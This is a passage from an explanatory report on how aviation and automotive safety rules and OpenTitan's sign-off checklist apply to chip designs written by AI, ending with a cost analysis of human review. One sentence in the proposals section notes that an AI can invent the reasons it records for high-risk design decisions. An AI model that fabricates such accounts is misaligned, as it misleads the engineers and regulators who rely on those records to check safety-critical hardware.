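Neither industry appears to have published rules specifically for AI-written hardware code. DO-254 is being revised, with a target date of March 2028, according to the European working group's page, EUROCAE's *Airborne Electronic Hardware Design Assurance*. The page lists multicore processors and model-based development as new technologies that may need guidance, but does not list AI. StClair (2025) reports in *RTCA Blog* that the committee wants to keep the standard independent of particular technologies and disrupt current development as little as possible.

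Most of the new aviation work concerns AI that operates in or alongside aircraft systems, such as an assistant for pilots. EASA's first proposed rules cover systems that learn from data and leave generative AI for later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. In June 2026, EASA released a draft of its technical guidance that adds coverage of reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. An AI that writes RTL raises a different issue because it may never run on the aircraft.

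The closest guidance is about qualifying tools. In a 2026 paper on its approach to AI, EASA proposes that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without such verification, EASA proposes qualifying the tool in proportion to the risk. The paper covers AI tools used by approved aviation organisations, not chip design in particular, but its principle closely matches the existing rules for design tools.

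Car makers may get more detailed guidance from the draft standard ISO 22440. It has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems. Until such standards are final, companies have to apply rules written for conventional tools.

### OpenTitan's sign-off checklist

Most chipmakers keep their sign-off checklists private, but the open-source security chip OpenTitan has a public one. Open Secura's *Signoff Checklist* reproduces an older version. Each block passes through design stages D1 to D3 and verification stages V1 to V3, with extra security stages in between. To reach V3, a block must pass its tests every night for at least a week, reach 100 percent code and functional coverage, and have every planned assertion proved by a tool.

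The checklist also requires judgement. An independent designer has to review the RTL before D3. The block's designers review its test plan with verification engineers, a software engineer, the chip architect and a security architect. If an AI agent wrote the block, the company has to decide who will take the designers' place in that review.

Proof and measurement can take over some of the checklist, but most items still contain a decision for people:

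| Checklist item | What tools can do | What a person has to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Complete the specification | Find cases with no stated result | What the product needs |
| Review the test plan | Check that planned situations occurred | Which situations matter |
| Prove all assertions | Carry out the proofs | Whether the assertions and assumptions are right |
| Reach 100 percent coverage | Measure it | Whether any excluded code is safe to exclude |
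| Review the RTL | Prove a rewrite equivalent to a reviewed version | How a new design works, and whether each part has a purpose |
| Review deleted flip-flops | List them | Which redundant parts were deliberate |
| Review security measures | Prove stated protections | What an attacker might want and how they might get it |

The review of deleted flip-flops could save the arbiter's second `last` register, which detects radiation faults but whose removal an equivalence proof would accept.

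The security review is the hardest to automate. Its participants list what the chip has to protect and how it is protected, and a security council decides whether people should also read the relevant RTL. According to OpenTitan's *Generalized Project Milestone Definitions*, this design stage takes much more work than the corresponding verification stage because of the security audit.

### Proposals for AI-written parts, and their cost

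In *当 AI 开始设计芯片，错误将第一次被写进硅里*, an opinion piece on the Chinese site Huxiu, Havenlon Labs (2026) makes four proposals for further rules on AI-written designs.

First, sign-off should include verification that does not come from the designer's AI. The experiments on shared mistakes support this, though they also suggest that a second AI model would not be independent enough by itself. This takes moderate effort if an engineer writes a short list of properties, and much more if a second team builds a complete testbench.

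Havenlon Labs also wants companies to record the reasons for high-risk decisions in a form that people can review. An AI can easily write such reasons, but it can also invent them, so engineers would have to spend time checking them. Limiting the rule to high-risk decisions keeps that work manageable.

A third proposal is a list of safety-critical structures that AI is not allowed to optimize away. This would be easy to enforce, since a tool can check whether the second `last` register is still there. The company would give up some savings in area or power. Somebody who understands the design would have to write the list, and any structure they missed would be unprotected.

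The last proposal would make explainability a condition for buying or approving infrastructure. As it stands, it is too vague to enforce, because a supplier could satisfy it with a well-written explanation that nobody had tested. A buyer could instead ask for a trial in which an outside engineer predicts the block's behaviour and makes a small change to it. This would cost more but be much harder to fake.

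Havenlon Labs also gives a reason not to make the rules too heavy. It cites an industry estimate that by the end of the decade chipmakers will need about 270,000 more engineers than current hiring trends would provide, and concludes that automation is necessary. AI is also already saving time. *'This is how AI should be used'* (Roach, 2026) reports that OpenAI developed its Jalapeño chip in half the typical time. Companies could lose much of that gain if a person had to read every AI-written line.

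At the pace of Hewlett-Packard's inspections, one person would need 67 to 111 hours to read 10,000 lines of code, which would cost roughly $10,000 to $17,000 at an assumed $150 an hour. If a respin costs $20 million, the reading pays for itself if it lowers the chance of one by a tenth of a percentage point. Reading a million lines would cost $1.0 to $1.7 million and would have to lower that chance by 5 to 8 points. A benefit that large is doubtful, because Hewlett-Packard's inspections found few major defects in code that had already passed simulation.

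This calculation favours reading selected blocks, such as those that handle secrets, control access to shared memory or have no trusted reference. But it counts only the company's own loss from a respin. A games console manufacturer pays for most of its mistakes, so it can reasonably choose how much checking to buy. A fault in an aircraft or a car can kill people who had no say in that choice, so regulators have good reason to require independent checks even when the checks cost the company more than they save it.
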